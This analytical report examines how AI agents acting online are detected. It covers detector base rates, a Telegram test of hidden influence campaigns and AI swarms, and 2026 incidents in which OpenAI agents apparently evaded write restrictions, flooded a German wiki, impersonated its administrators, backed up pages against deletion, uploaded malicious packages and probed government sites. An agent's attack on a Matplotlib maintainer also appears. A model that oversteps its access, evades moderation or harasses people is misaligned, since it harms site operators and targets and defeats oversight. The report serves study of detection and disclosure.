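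The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 18 times as probable for an automated account as for a human one (0.90 / 0.05). Before the test, the odds that an account was automated were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%. The flag is strong evidence, but automated accounts are so rare that a flagged account is still probably human.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of accounts that really are automated:

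| Automated accounts among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Nobody knows what share of social media accounts language models run. Wang and colleagues cite an older estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots, but that estimate included simple automation of every kind.

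Their own detector has the same problem. Its scores on the first dataset imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 of the 228 human accounts it was tested on, or 1.75%. Half the accounts in that dataset were bots. If only 1% of accounts were automated and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 272 accounts in 10,000, and only 36% of those would be automated. Its accuracy would still be about 98%, but that figure means little here because a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

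A platform can respond by raising the threshold, so that it flags fewer people but misses more bots. It can also use the flag only to choose which accounts get a second check, such as a request to verify a phone number again. That is sensible, because a wrongful ban does far more harm than the minor inconvenience of a check. But it also means an account that looks only slightly suspicious will probably survive.

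An automated account may also be acting with authorisation. Most of the 90 flagged automated accounts would probably be ordinary spam, customer-service bots or campaigns that people run on purpose. If one of the 100 automated accounts belonged to a rogue agent, the detector would have a 90% chance of flagging it, but the flag would not distinguish it from the roughly 584 other flagged accounts.

### Why wide influence is easier to detect

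An agent can make itself harder to find by doing less, but then fewer people see what it writes. Suppose each post gets 50 views and an account posts twice a day. One account gets 3,000 views in a month, and 300 accounts get 900,000. Views grow in proportion to the number of accounts, but the number of pairs that a coordination detector can compare grows much faster, from none with one account to 44,850 with 300.

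In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this trade-off with real data from Telegram, a messaging app with public broadcast channels. They collected about a million messages from 195 channels covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They added fictional campaigns to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign had between 5 and 20 channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus a few posts promoting an invented story. Because they had written the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

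Simple detectors, which looked for copied text, shared links or simultaneous posting, worked only on campaigns with the pattern they were designed to catch. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. When each campaign channel promoted the story four times a day, this detector ranked the campaign channels above nearly all the real ones, even when the campaign used different wording, different posting times or two languages.

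The detector did much worse when each channel promoted the story only once a day. It still ranked most campaign channels above most real ones, with an AUC of 0.94 in one version and 0.87 in another. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. The others were real channels that resembled each other, often because they relayed the same news agencies.

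When set to catch eight of the ten channels in the harder quiet campaign, the detector also wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32. It flagged 30% of the real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a platform that used this method to catch quiet campaigns could punish some political communities much more than others.

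The campaigns lasted only two weeks and used new channels. A longer campaign would give a detector more posts to compare, while established channels might look less suspicious. The experiment still supports the trade-off well, because the quiet campaign was already hard to find with ten channels. One account posting at the same rate would be even harder to find, since a coordination detector would have no other accounts to match it with.

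The Zurich experiment gives a rough idea of what a fairly quiet operation can achieve. Over four months, dozens of accounts together posted about 15 comments a day and earned 137 deltas. Other readers may have changed their minds without saying so, but 137 deltas is a small effect on public opinion for a fairly large effort.

The trade-off has exceptions. A ranking system can show one post from an obscure account to a million people if the first readers respond strongly. An agent can't count on this, but one that posts for long enough may get lucky. A single reply that convinces a journalist or a councillor might also have more effect than a thousand replies to people with less influence. And many agents built on the same model could push opinion in the same direction without communicating, because they have the same habits.

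Detection may also get harder as AI-written text becomes common. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated their test inside a simulated Telegram where language models wrote for every channel. All the detectors failed, mainly because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar in meaning as real ones, so they all looked coordinated. Real users who draft posts with AI won't be that uniform, but their posts could become more alike. In the same simulation, ordinary channels that saw the campaign's posts began repeating its story in their own words, and the detector flagged some of them too. A moderator who relied on it would have trouble telling the campaign's members from the people they had persuaded.

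### Whether AI swarms escape the trade-off

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which Science published in January 2026, makes the strongest case that AI could influence many people while staying hidden. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One person might run thousands of such personas. Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents that write and behave differently from one another could avoid detection, because detectors look for accounts that are suspiciously alike.

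The Telegram results support part of this argument. Varied text defeated the simpler detectors. But the campaigns still had a message to promote, and when they promoted it often, the detector that compared meanings found them however they worded it. A swarm could use more accounts so that each promoted the message less often, but it would then need to obtain those accounts and keep them from being banned. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) calls manipulation by coordinated agents "fundamentally difficult to detect", which seems right for campaigns that rarely promote their message but too strong for those that promote it often.

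Reaching people is a separate difficulty. Schroeder and colleagues describe Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which people ran the fake accounts. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. It probably could, but cheaper writing doesn't by itself bring in readers who weren't already following accounts of that kind. A swarm would have to gain acceptance in new communities, and that it could do so at scale is still a prediction. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and call detection an arms race in which defenders should aim to raise attackers' costs rather than stop every attack.

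Some of the defences it proposes have drawbacks. Requiring people to prove they are human would exclude many who lack identification, and an attacker could still hijack a verified account. Platforms also have a reason not to search thoroughly for fake accounts, which add to the activity figures that bring in revenue.

The paper is about deliberate misuse, so its swarms start with advantages that a rogue agent would lack. A person chooses the objective, pays the bills, supplies the accounts and can replace them after a ban. An agent that had escaped its operator would have to do all of this while avoiding both the platform and its own developer, and models were weakest at keeping themselves running in the 2025 tests. One quiet account could plausibly last for months, especially if an inattentive operator kept paying for it. A large network that an agent had built by itself seems much less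 likely on this evidence.

A rogue agent might not need to build its own network of accounts. Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of agents could develop new norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them. A swarm that changed in this way would already have accounts, personas and funding. It would look the same to a platform as it had before, and its operator would be best placed to notice the change.

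## Agents that acted on public websites before anyone identified them

In the spring of 2026, AI agents posted on public websites for weeks without authorisation from the company running them. The people in charge of at least two of those sites noticed within days and started deleting the posts, but nobody outside the company publicly identified the source until September. The best-documented case is DseWiki, a German programming wiki that agents used as a message board.

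### A timed task and a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, worked out what the agents did there from the wiki's public edit history, which preserves most of the pages that were later deleted. Their best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed research task, though they can't tell whether it was part of training or testing.

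Each agent had to look up answers to a series of questions, usually five. It might have nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, then only 65 seconds for the second. During the break it could search the web but didn't know what the next question would be. OpenAI let the agents read the web but tried to stop them from writing to it.

The time limits made notes from other agents very valuable. Many agents got questions that others had already answered, so an agent that found those answers could skip the research. An agent that learned the later questions in advance could prepare for them during the break. The agents discovered that some old websites accept edits in ways that OpenAI's restrictions didn't cover.

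The agents first tried to edit a different public wiki on 11 May and succeeded in editing DseWiki on 24 May. For about three weeks they mostly left lists of useful links. On 16 June they began messaging each other on a large scale, and over the next seven days they made around 13,000 of the roughly 17,000 DseWiki edits that Von Arx and colleagues attribute to agents. They signed with more than 3,700 different names, but that isn't necessarily the number of agents, since one agent could use several names. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions, tried to exploit weaknesses in the wiki and impersonated its administrators.

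It is unclear how so many separate agents ended up on the same obscure site. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. If agents that happened to use the wiki scored better, training would have reinforced whatever led them there, and later agents would have been inclined to go there from the start. This habit would be emergent, like the lies that models learned from users' approval. OpenAI would have to check its training records to confirm this explanation.

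### Who noticed, and when

DseWiki's moderator noticed the posts and removed them on 2 June, when there were still fairly few. After the surge on 16 June, the moderator couldn't keep up. On 19 June an agent warned the others that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, and agents began making backup copies with names that would come last. The moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links, and the moderator restored it nine times.

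The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that the moderator needed about five more weeks to repair the site.

So the moderator had seen the activity and fought it for weeks, but took it for spam. Others learned of it much later:

| Who | When they noticed or learned | Days after the first edit on DseWiki |
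|---|---|---|
| The wiki's moderator | 2 June | 9 |
| OpenAI staff | 21 June at the latest | 28 |
| Outside researchers | late August | about 95 |
| The public | 4 September | 103 |

Ordinary users are missing from the table because DseWiki had hardly any. The date for OpenAI staff comes from the wiki's visitor logs. Von Arx and colleagues found that on 21 June people began viewing the agents' pages from internet addresses registered to OpenAI, and the agents stopped the next day. They think OpenAI probably intervened. The run could also have ended on schedule, but then it would be a coincidence that it ended the day after the visits began.

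The agents did little to hide where they came from. About half their names seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters report, says some messages discussed avoiding detection, while Mynavi News reports the researchers found no intent in the posts to conceal anything. Either way, concealment can't be the main reason outsiders took three months to identify the agents, because the agents' names were on public pages the whole time. Few people had any reason to look at the wiki.

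The researchers found it while looking for stray agents after the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Willison, they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site an agent might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. They then searched the sites it named.

### How strong the link to OpenAI was

A name like "OpenAIResearcher" is weak evidence because a prankster could have typed it. Von Arx and colleagues had better evidence in the server records. Of the edits they attributed to agents, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Many other companies use Azure, but within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from an address that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-reading tool. The wiki received 380,901 requests from such addresses in June alone.

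An outside customer could still have been running OpenAI's models. The researchers thought this unlikely because activity on that scale, for that long, would have been unusual and expensive for anyone but an AI company. The visits by OpenAI staff also suggested that the run was internal. None of these clues is conclusive, but an impostor would have had trouble producing all of them.

OpenAI first told Reuters that it couldn't comment on a report it hadn't seen. On 5 September, it publicly acknowledged the "wiki incident" and called it a new kind of case in which misalignment had affected the real world. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

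### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI staff visited the wiki 75 days before the researchers published their report. Reuters' sources said officials learned of the incident only weeks before publication. Both dates could be right, since an engineer who stops a misbehaving run may not tell senior management, or may not realise how much the agents have written. The sources also said some people at the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

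Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that OpenAI also left the wiki out of its 31 August reply to a letter from Congress. He thinks one of the questions in the letter plainly covered such incidents, and he calls the omission a cover-up. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites where anyone might find it. The reason for the omission has not been established.

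According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI explained its silence by saying that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company's August report on Hugging Face did describe agents building makeshift message boards, which helps explain why OpenAI said nothing about the wiki afterwards, but not why it said nothing in June.

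Independent investigators with access to OpenAI's internal records didn't report the wiki either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but the period they covered began on 26 June, four days after the wiki's agents went quiet.

Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said that OpenAI had not contacted him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. He said it was important not to blame the AI, because responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it".

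### The search for more sites

Within hours of the report, volunteers found similar traces elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Axios that he gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. Others matched text that appeared on both DseWiki and another site at about the same time, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa.

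By 9 September, Reuters had seen findings from six individuals or groups, whose counts differed. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new ones, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters couldn't verify each claim, but everyone it interviewed agreed there were more than 10. Most lists shared a core of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners run by two universities.

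Much of the activity the volunteers found was small in scale. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about one question on Iowa's cancer statistics. DeGraff also found that agents had downloaded public crime figures from an FBI website, using access keys that other people had left exposed online. The agents didn't break into a private database.

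Axios reported that much of this was unconfirmed and that volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. Text that matches the agents' writing is good evidence if it is long and unusual, but a shared topic or common username is weaker evidence, because people also look up topics such as cancer rates. After the researchers published their data on 4 September, anyone could have copied the agents' phrases onto another site as a joke. A trace is much more convincing if the site's own records show it was there before the report.

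Some later discoveries are better supported. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, studied the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found that from 6 March onwards, more than two months before the first edits on DseWiki, agents had used the service to reach data they couldn't get directly. One type of activity on the service collapsed on the day the wiki's agents stopped. This makes it more likely that the agents stopped because of something on OpenAI's side, since the wiki moderator's deletions wouldn't have stopped agents from using a different site.

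Some of these agents also tried to break into three public data providers, including an Australian government health website. Cable and colleagues found no sign that the agents succeeded, but the public records are incomplete. On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

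Cable and colleagues are less sure about simpler attempts to collect data in November 2025, which may have come from different agents. They think the agents may have learned to get around access limits over one or more training runs, since the methods became more inventive between November and June, though they say the evidence doesn't prove this. Such learning would fit Willison's suggestion about the wiki.

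### How RubyGems responded

The same wave of activity reached RubyGems, a much busier site than DseWiki. It is a public library where programmers download packages of ready-made code. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, date the agents' first package to 5 May. On 11 and 12 May the agents submitted more than 2,000 packages.

RubyGems' security team reacted quickly. It closed the site to new users on 12 May, reported the next day that the flood had stopped, and removed more than 500 malicious packages. This worked much better than one moderator deleting pages by hand, but new programmers couldn't sign up until registration reopened on 16 May. Agents still uploaded five more packages in late May and 83 on 18 June.

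Like DseWiki's moderator, the security companies that studied the packages in May could not work out who was responsible. They gave the campaign a name, but its purpose puzzled them because the packages collected public information from British local government websites. A human attacker would have had little reason to get that information through RubyGems, but agents that had to look things up and couldn't reach a page directly had more reason to do so. Kitts and colleagues named OpenAI as the source on 11 September, and NDTV later listed RubyGems among the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged only after outsiders had reported them.

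Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. That clue had been public since May, but it would mean little to someone who assumed a person was behind the attack.

### How long discovery takes

RubyGems acted 7 days after the first known package, and DseWiki's moderator acted 9 days after the first edit there. The public learned who was responsible much later, after 129 days for RubyGems and 103 days for DseWiki. The traces that Cable and colleagues found became public 201 days after 6 March. All of these delays may turn out to be longer, since they are counted from the earliest activity found so far.

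An incident can also remain undisclosed for months after a company's staff discover it. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its policy on when to disclose such cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates including 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the public learned of those cases 114, 69 and 38 days after OpenAI did. These delays don't include the time OpenAI took to discover the behaviour. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model that couldn't find a source during a test uploaded a file to the internet and then cited it.

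OpenAI now aims to disclose incidents faster. It plans to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It has set no deadline for complex cases, which would probably have included the wiki, with its thousands of posts on someone else's site. OpenAI also decides which incidents to publish, so future delays could be shorter because it discloses incidents faster or just because it chooses easier cases.

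### What carries over to a large platform

DseWiki was an unusually easy place for agents to operate. It had one active moderator and almost no readers who might complain. The agents didn't need followers or believable personas, because they were writing for other agents that already knew where to look. On a social network, an account that posted thousands of lists of statistics would attract no audience and would probably get banned quickly.

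The agents also didn't have to keep themselves running, because OpenAI supplied the computers. Each agent probably ran only as long as its task lasted. The message board stayed active for weeks because new agents kept arriving, and the posts stopped when the agents stopped coming. In all these incidents, agents exceeded their instructions while somebody else paid to run them. That is easier than an agent sustaining itself without an operator, which didn't happen in any of them.

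The wiki is also poor evidence about manipulating the public, including how well such agents would persuade people and how readers would react to them. Impersonating an administrator is deceptive, but the agents were mostly looking for answers to questions about things like tobacco use and weren't trying to change anyone's opinions.

Other parts of these cases probably do apply to social media. RubyGems shows that even a well-run site can detect and remove automated activity without learning that rogue agents were behind it. Social platforms would have the same difficulty, since they deal with spam constantly and have little reason to investigate where each banned account came from. DseWiki's agents stood out because the site normally received two edits a year. A few hundred similar posts would be much harder to notice on a platform that receives millions a day.

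The agents also responded to moderation, though nobody had told them to fight moderators. They needed to keep their notes, so they made copies when pages disappeared. An agent promoting a campaign to save a hospital would have a similar reason to open new accounts after a ban. It is uncertain how well it could do this on a platform that checks accounts. RubyGems stopped most of the uploads by closing registration.

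Identifying the source could be harder on a social network. Researchers recognised the wiki's agents by their strange names, repeated phrases and the obscure questions they were answering. An agent posing as a local nurse would write about ordinary things in ordinary language. Outsiders also usually couldn't check the platform's connection records, whereas anyone could read DseWiki's logs.

### The incidents nobody has found

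Any list of known incidents leaves out the ones that nobody has discovered, and this affects more than the total. It also makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose that ten agents start misbehaving on 1 January, and that five get found after 60 days and the other five after 500. A list compiled at the end of the year would contain only the first five, with a typical delay of 60 days, although half the agents had gone undiscovered all year. (The numbers are invented.)

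The search was also biased towards certain agents, because volunteers looked for names and phrases from DseWiki and so were bound to find mostly the same group of agents, or others very like it. Agents from another company, or ones that never mentioned where they came from, could have been active on the same sites without matching those terms. The predominance of OpenAI's agents in these reports is therefore weak evidence that they misbehave more than competitors' agents.

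Researchers could estimate how many sites the volunteers missed by comparing their lists, as ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of catching and marking. If one person finds 18 sites, another finds 23, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 18 × 23 / 15, or about 28. The method assumes independent searches, but the volunteers started from the same data and shared their results. Their lists therefore overlap more than independent ones would, which would make the estimate too low. The method also can't count sites that deleted their records or never kept any. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had "no idea how much is out there".

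## Telling an autonomous agent from one directed by a person

Server records can trace posts to a company's computers, as they did for the German wiki, without showing whether a person told the agent what to write. A person may have chosen the timing, subject or every word of a post that software published. People often overlook this and conclude that nobody was behind a post because software typed it. "Autonomous" can mean that nobody typed the post, that nobody prompted the agent at that moment, or that nobody chose the content in advance.

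### The claims about Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, is the largest public test of this problem so far. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's computer and accounts. Plain text files control each agent, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality, and HEARTBEAT.md, which lists what to do each time the program wakes it.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours of the site's opening. They discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control.

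Within days, security researchers at Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and it showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media found that the same flaw let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site. These findings show that people could have written the famous posts and that some of the evidence was fake, but not which of the remaining posts came from agents acting without prompting.

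### A clue in the timing

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to tell the two apart by when agents posted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals. A person who tells the agent to post whenever they have an idea will make those intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean.

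Suppose one agent's posts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours apart. The mean is 4.05 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.13 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.03. Another agent's posts are 0.2, 9, 1 and 14 hours apart. The mean is 6.05 hours and the standard deviation is about 6.6 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.09. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

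Li treated coefficients below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting, those above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and those in between as ambiguous. The agent with a coefficient of 1.09 would narrowly count as human-influenced. That figure uses the usual sample formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three when there are four intervals. Dividing by four instead gives 0.95, which is ambiguous. Li classified accounts with as few as five posts, and for accounts that small, the choice between two standard formulas can change the label.

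The data covered Moltbook's first two weeks and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 agents had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced range and 29.9% in between. These percentages apply only to the more active accounts, not to all agents or all posts.

### Where six famous stories began

Li then searched for the first post on each of six subjects that had made headlines, and checked the timing of the account that wrote it. He also compared how common each subject was before a security shutdown and after the site restarted. His theory was that content that depended on people would fade when they had to log their agents in again.

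| Subject | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of content after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
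| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with an account in the autonomous range, but only 15.3% of classifiable accounts were in that range. The chance that four accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous ones is about 51% (0.847⁴). The absence of autonomous originators is therefore weak evidence that people started these stories.

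The declines in some subjects after the restart are also ambiguous. Agents mentioned "my human" much less often, which Li attributed to a disruption in the site's automated suggestions, one of which had been to tell others how an agent had helped its human. Yet a similar decline in other subjects counted as evidence that people had been promoting them. A subject that fills a site in its first week may also fade in the second because the novelty has worn off, whether a person or an agent started it.

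The search was crude. Its keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and its earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Language models write fluently about error correction, so the sophisticated writing that Li thought suggested careful human composition could also have come from a model.

The author of that post was apparently an agent called Dominus. In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of Moltbook's agents, Lewis (2026) found that on the same day Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software was posting the comments. It is still unknown whether a person had told Dominus to raise the subject of consciousness.

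Agents' posts about their identity could also result from the files that came with OpenClaw, without an operator's prompting or a spontaneous awakening. Lewis quotes the standard SOUL.md, which includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Thousands of agents that read this each time they started could be expected to write about who they were becoming. In that case, the template's author influenced them, but may never have seen Moltbook.

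### Irregular timing without a person

The timing method assumes that an agent left alone will post at regular intervals, but Lewis lists several reasons it might not. Somebody may mention the agent and trigger a reply, the site may limit its requests so that it has to retry, the laptop it runs on may shut down, or its user's paid allowance may run out.

An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post, which raises the coefficient of variation. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and has a fixed, independent chance *p* of posting each time. The coefficient is the square root of (1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its wakings would have a coefficient of 0.71 and count as ambiguous, even though nobody prompted it. To fall below 0.5, it must post at more than three-quarters of its wakings.

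An agent's settings can also affect how it is classified. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that OpenClaw lets users limit the hours when an agent wakes. If an agent posted every hour from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. and then stopped for the night, its coefficient would be 1.40. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, even though its schedule is perfectly predictable.

The agents also did not all follow one schedule. Li describes a cycle of at least four hours, but *Agents of Chaos* gives OpenClaw's default as 30 minutes, or an hour in some set-ups. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice as often as one post every four hours would allow. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used its own Moltbook agents, which were woken every 20 minutes. The researchers restarted some sessions by hand after technical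 failures, which made the timing less regular but gave the agents no instructions about what to write.

Timing also varies between products. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared agents as they browsed websites and found that Claude and Gemini sent requests at fairly consistent intervals, while ChatGPT's intervals varied widely. The study measured gaps between requests within a task, not between posts, but it shows that irregular timing can come from the software itself.

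Moltbook itself provides the most direct counterexample to the general rule that irregular timing indicates a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their 40-day study, and 99 had irregular timing. Yet their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, which produces a high coefficient even though no person could be typing. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li used only posts, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

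### The shutdown as a check

Li had no list of posts known to have been prompted by people, so he could not measure how often the method was wrong. He relied instead on what he called a natural experiment. The security breach had forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and operators had to log their agents in again when it restarted. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were directing the irregular accounts.

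The difference is large, but the reset affected every agent. An operator who promptly logs an agent back in is paying attention, but may still give it no direction on what to write. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. He attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people re-engaged, which is the opposite of his explanation for the first six hours.

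The shutdown may also have caused the irregularity it was supposed to test. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, except for one 48-hour gap while the site was down, that gap would raise its coefficient from 0 to about 1.1, which is in the human-influenced range. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If he left it in, it would tend to make agents that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it look irregular, but not agents that quit before it or joined after it. Early returners would then look more irregular than average even if nobody had prompted them.

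Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li's methods section puts it between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is about 68 hours, not the stated 44. Starting a day later would give 44 hours, and the introduction does mention 1 February. But Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a spike in activity around 2 February, and Lewis quotes a post from that day, so Moltbook doesn't seem to have been inactive for the whole of either period. Li says that he produced the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

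Two other comparisons might have supported the method. Li scored posts for signs such as promotional language, and checked the X accounts of the agents' owners for signs such as having no followers. Neither was significantly associated with timing (P = 0.20 and 0.42), and both associations were very weak (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That could be true, since an operator might schedule advertisements or prompt a thoughtful essay on a whim. But the same results would appear if timing had little to do with human involvement. Because timing agrees with neither of the other measures, it needs strong support from other evidence, and the shutdown doesn't provide it.

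Li's broader conclusion, that people were behind much of what made Moltbook famous, may well be right. The open database and the faked screenshots support it better than the coefficients do.

### Regular agents with human instructions

Low coefficients have the opposite weakness. Suppose an operator writes an instruction file telling an agent to attack the councillors who want to close the town's hospital, and the agent does so every four hours. Its coefficient would be close to zero, so Li's method would class it as autonomous, even though a person chose the target and the message. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) considers Moltbook agents generally closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, because files written by people set their beliefs, manner and subjects.

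Posting speed also doesn't show whether an agent is acting autonomously. On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, all with a slogan that included "No more humans". 10a Labs found a second account running the same campaigns and thinks one operator probably controlled both. The posts were spam, most likely sent by a short script that somebody had written, though a reader who saw only the posts might have taken them for a machine uprising.

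Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from very fast posting. Li found four accounts that produced 32% of the comments collected in the first ten days, often within seconds of each other on the same post, and concluded that a single person was running them. Lewis found that an agent called eudaemon_0 had published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart, and concluded that no person could have been controlling it. Both findings show that software was posting, but not who decided what it should post. The subjects eudaemon_0 wrote about most, trust and security between agents, closely matched a security tool it was building for its user, so the user may have influenced what it wrote.

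Following an idea from agent to agent can reveal more than timing does. Lewis traced the spread of *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. An agent called AI-Noon, which served a Muslim household in Singapore and was set up with prayer reminders and Sufi teachings, explained the practice on 29 January. Eudaemon_0 began using AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours and later applied *isnad* to checking where agents' software came from. Other agents then used the idea in more than 4,600 posts and comments.

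A person had evidently given AI-Noon its religious material, but nothing suggests that anyone planned for it to become a security metaphor across the site. This is better evidence of emergence than any of the six famous stories, because readers can trace the idea's origin and how it changed. It isn't proof, since operators could have privately suggested the term to their agents.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

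A single agent can be as hard to interpret as a whole site. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which went by MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name, accused him of gatekeeping and claimed he had decided AI agents weren't welcome as contributors.

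Early readers disagreed about whether the agent had acted autonomously. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the profile used the crustacean emoji popular among OpenClaw users. He thought the agent was autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it an "alleged AI agent" and recalled how much human activity on Moltbook had passed for AI behaviour. Shambaugh said in an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he hadn't been sure at first either.

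He then looked for clues, which he set out in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account had been active for 59 hours without a break, during which it proposed the code, attacked him and later apologized. It had researched him and published posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts contained invented facts and read like AI writing.

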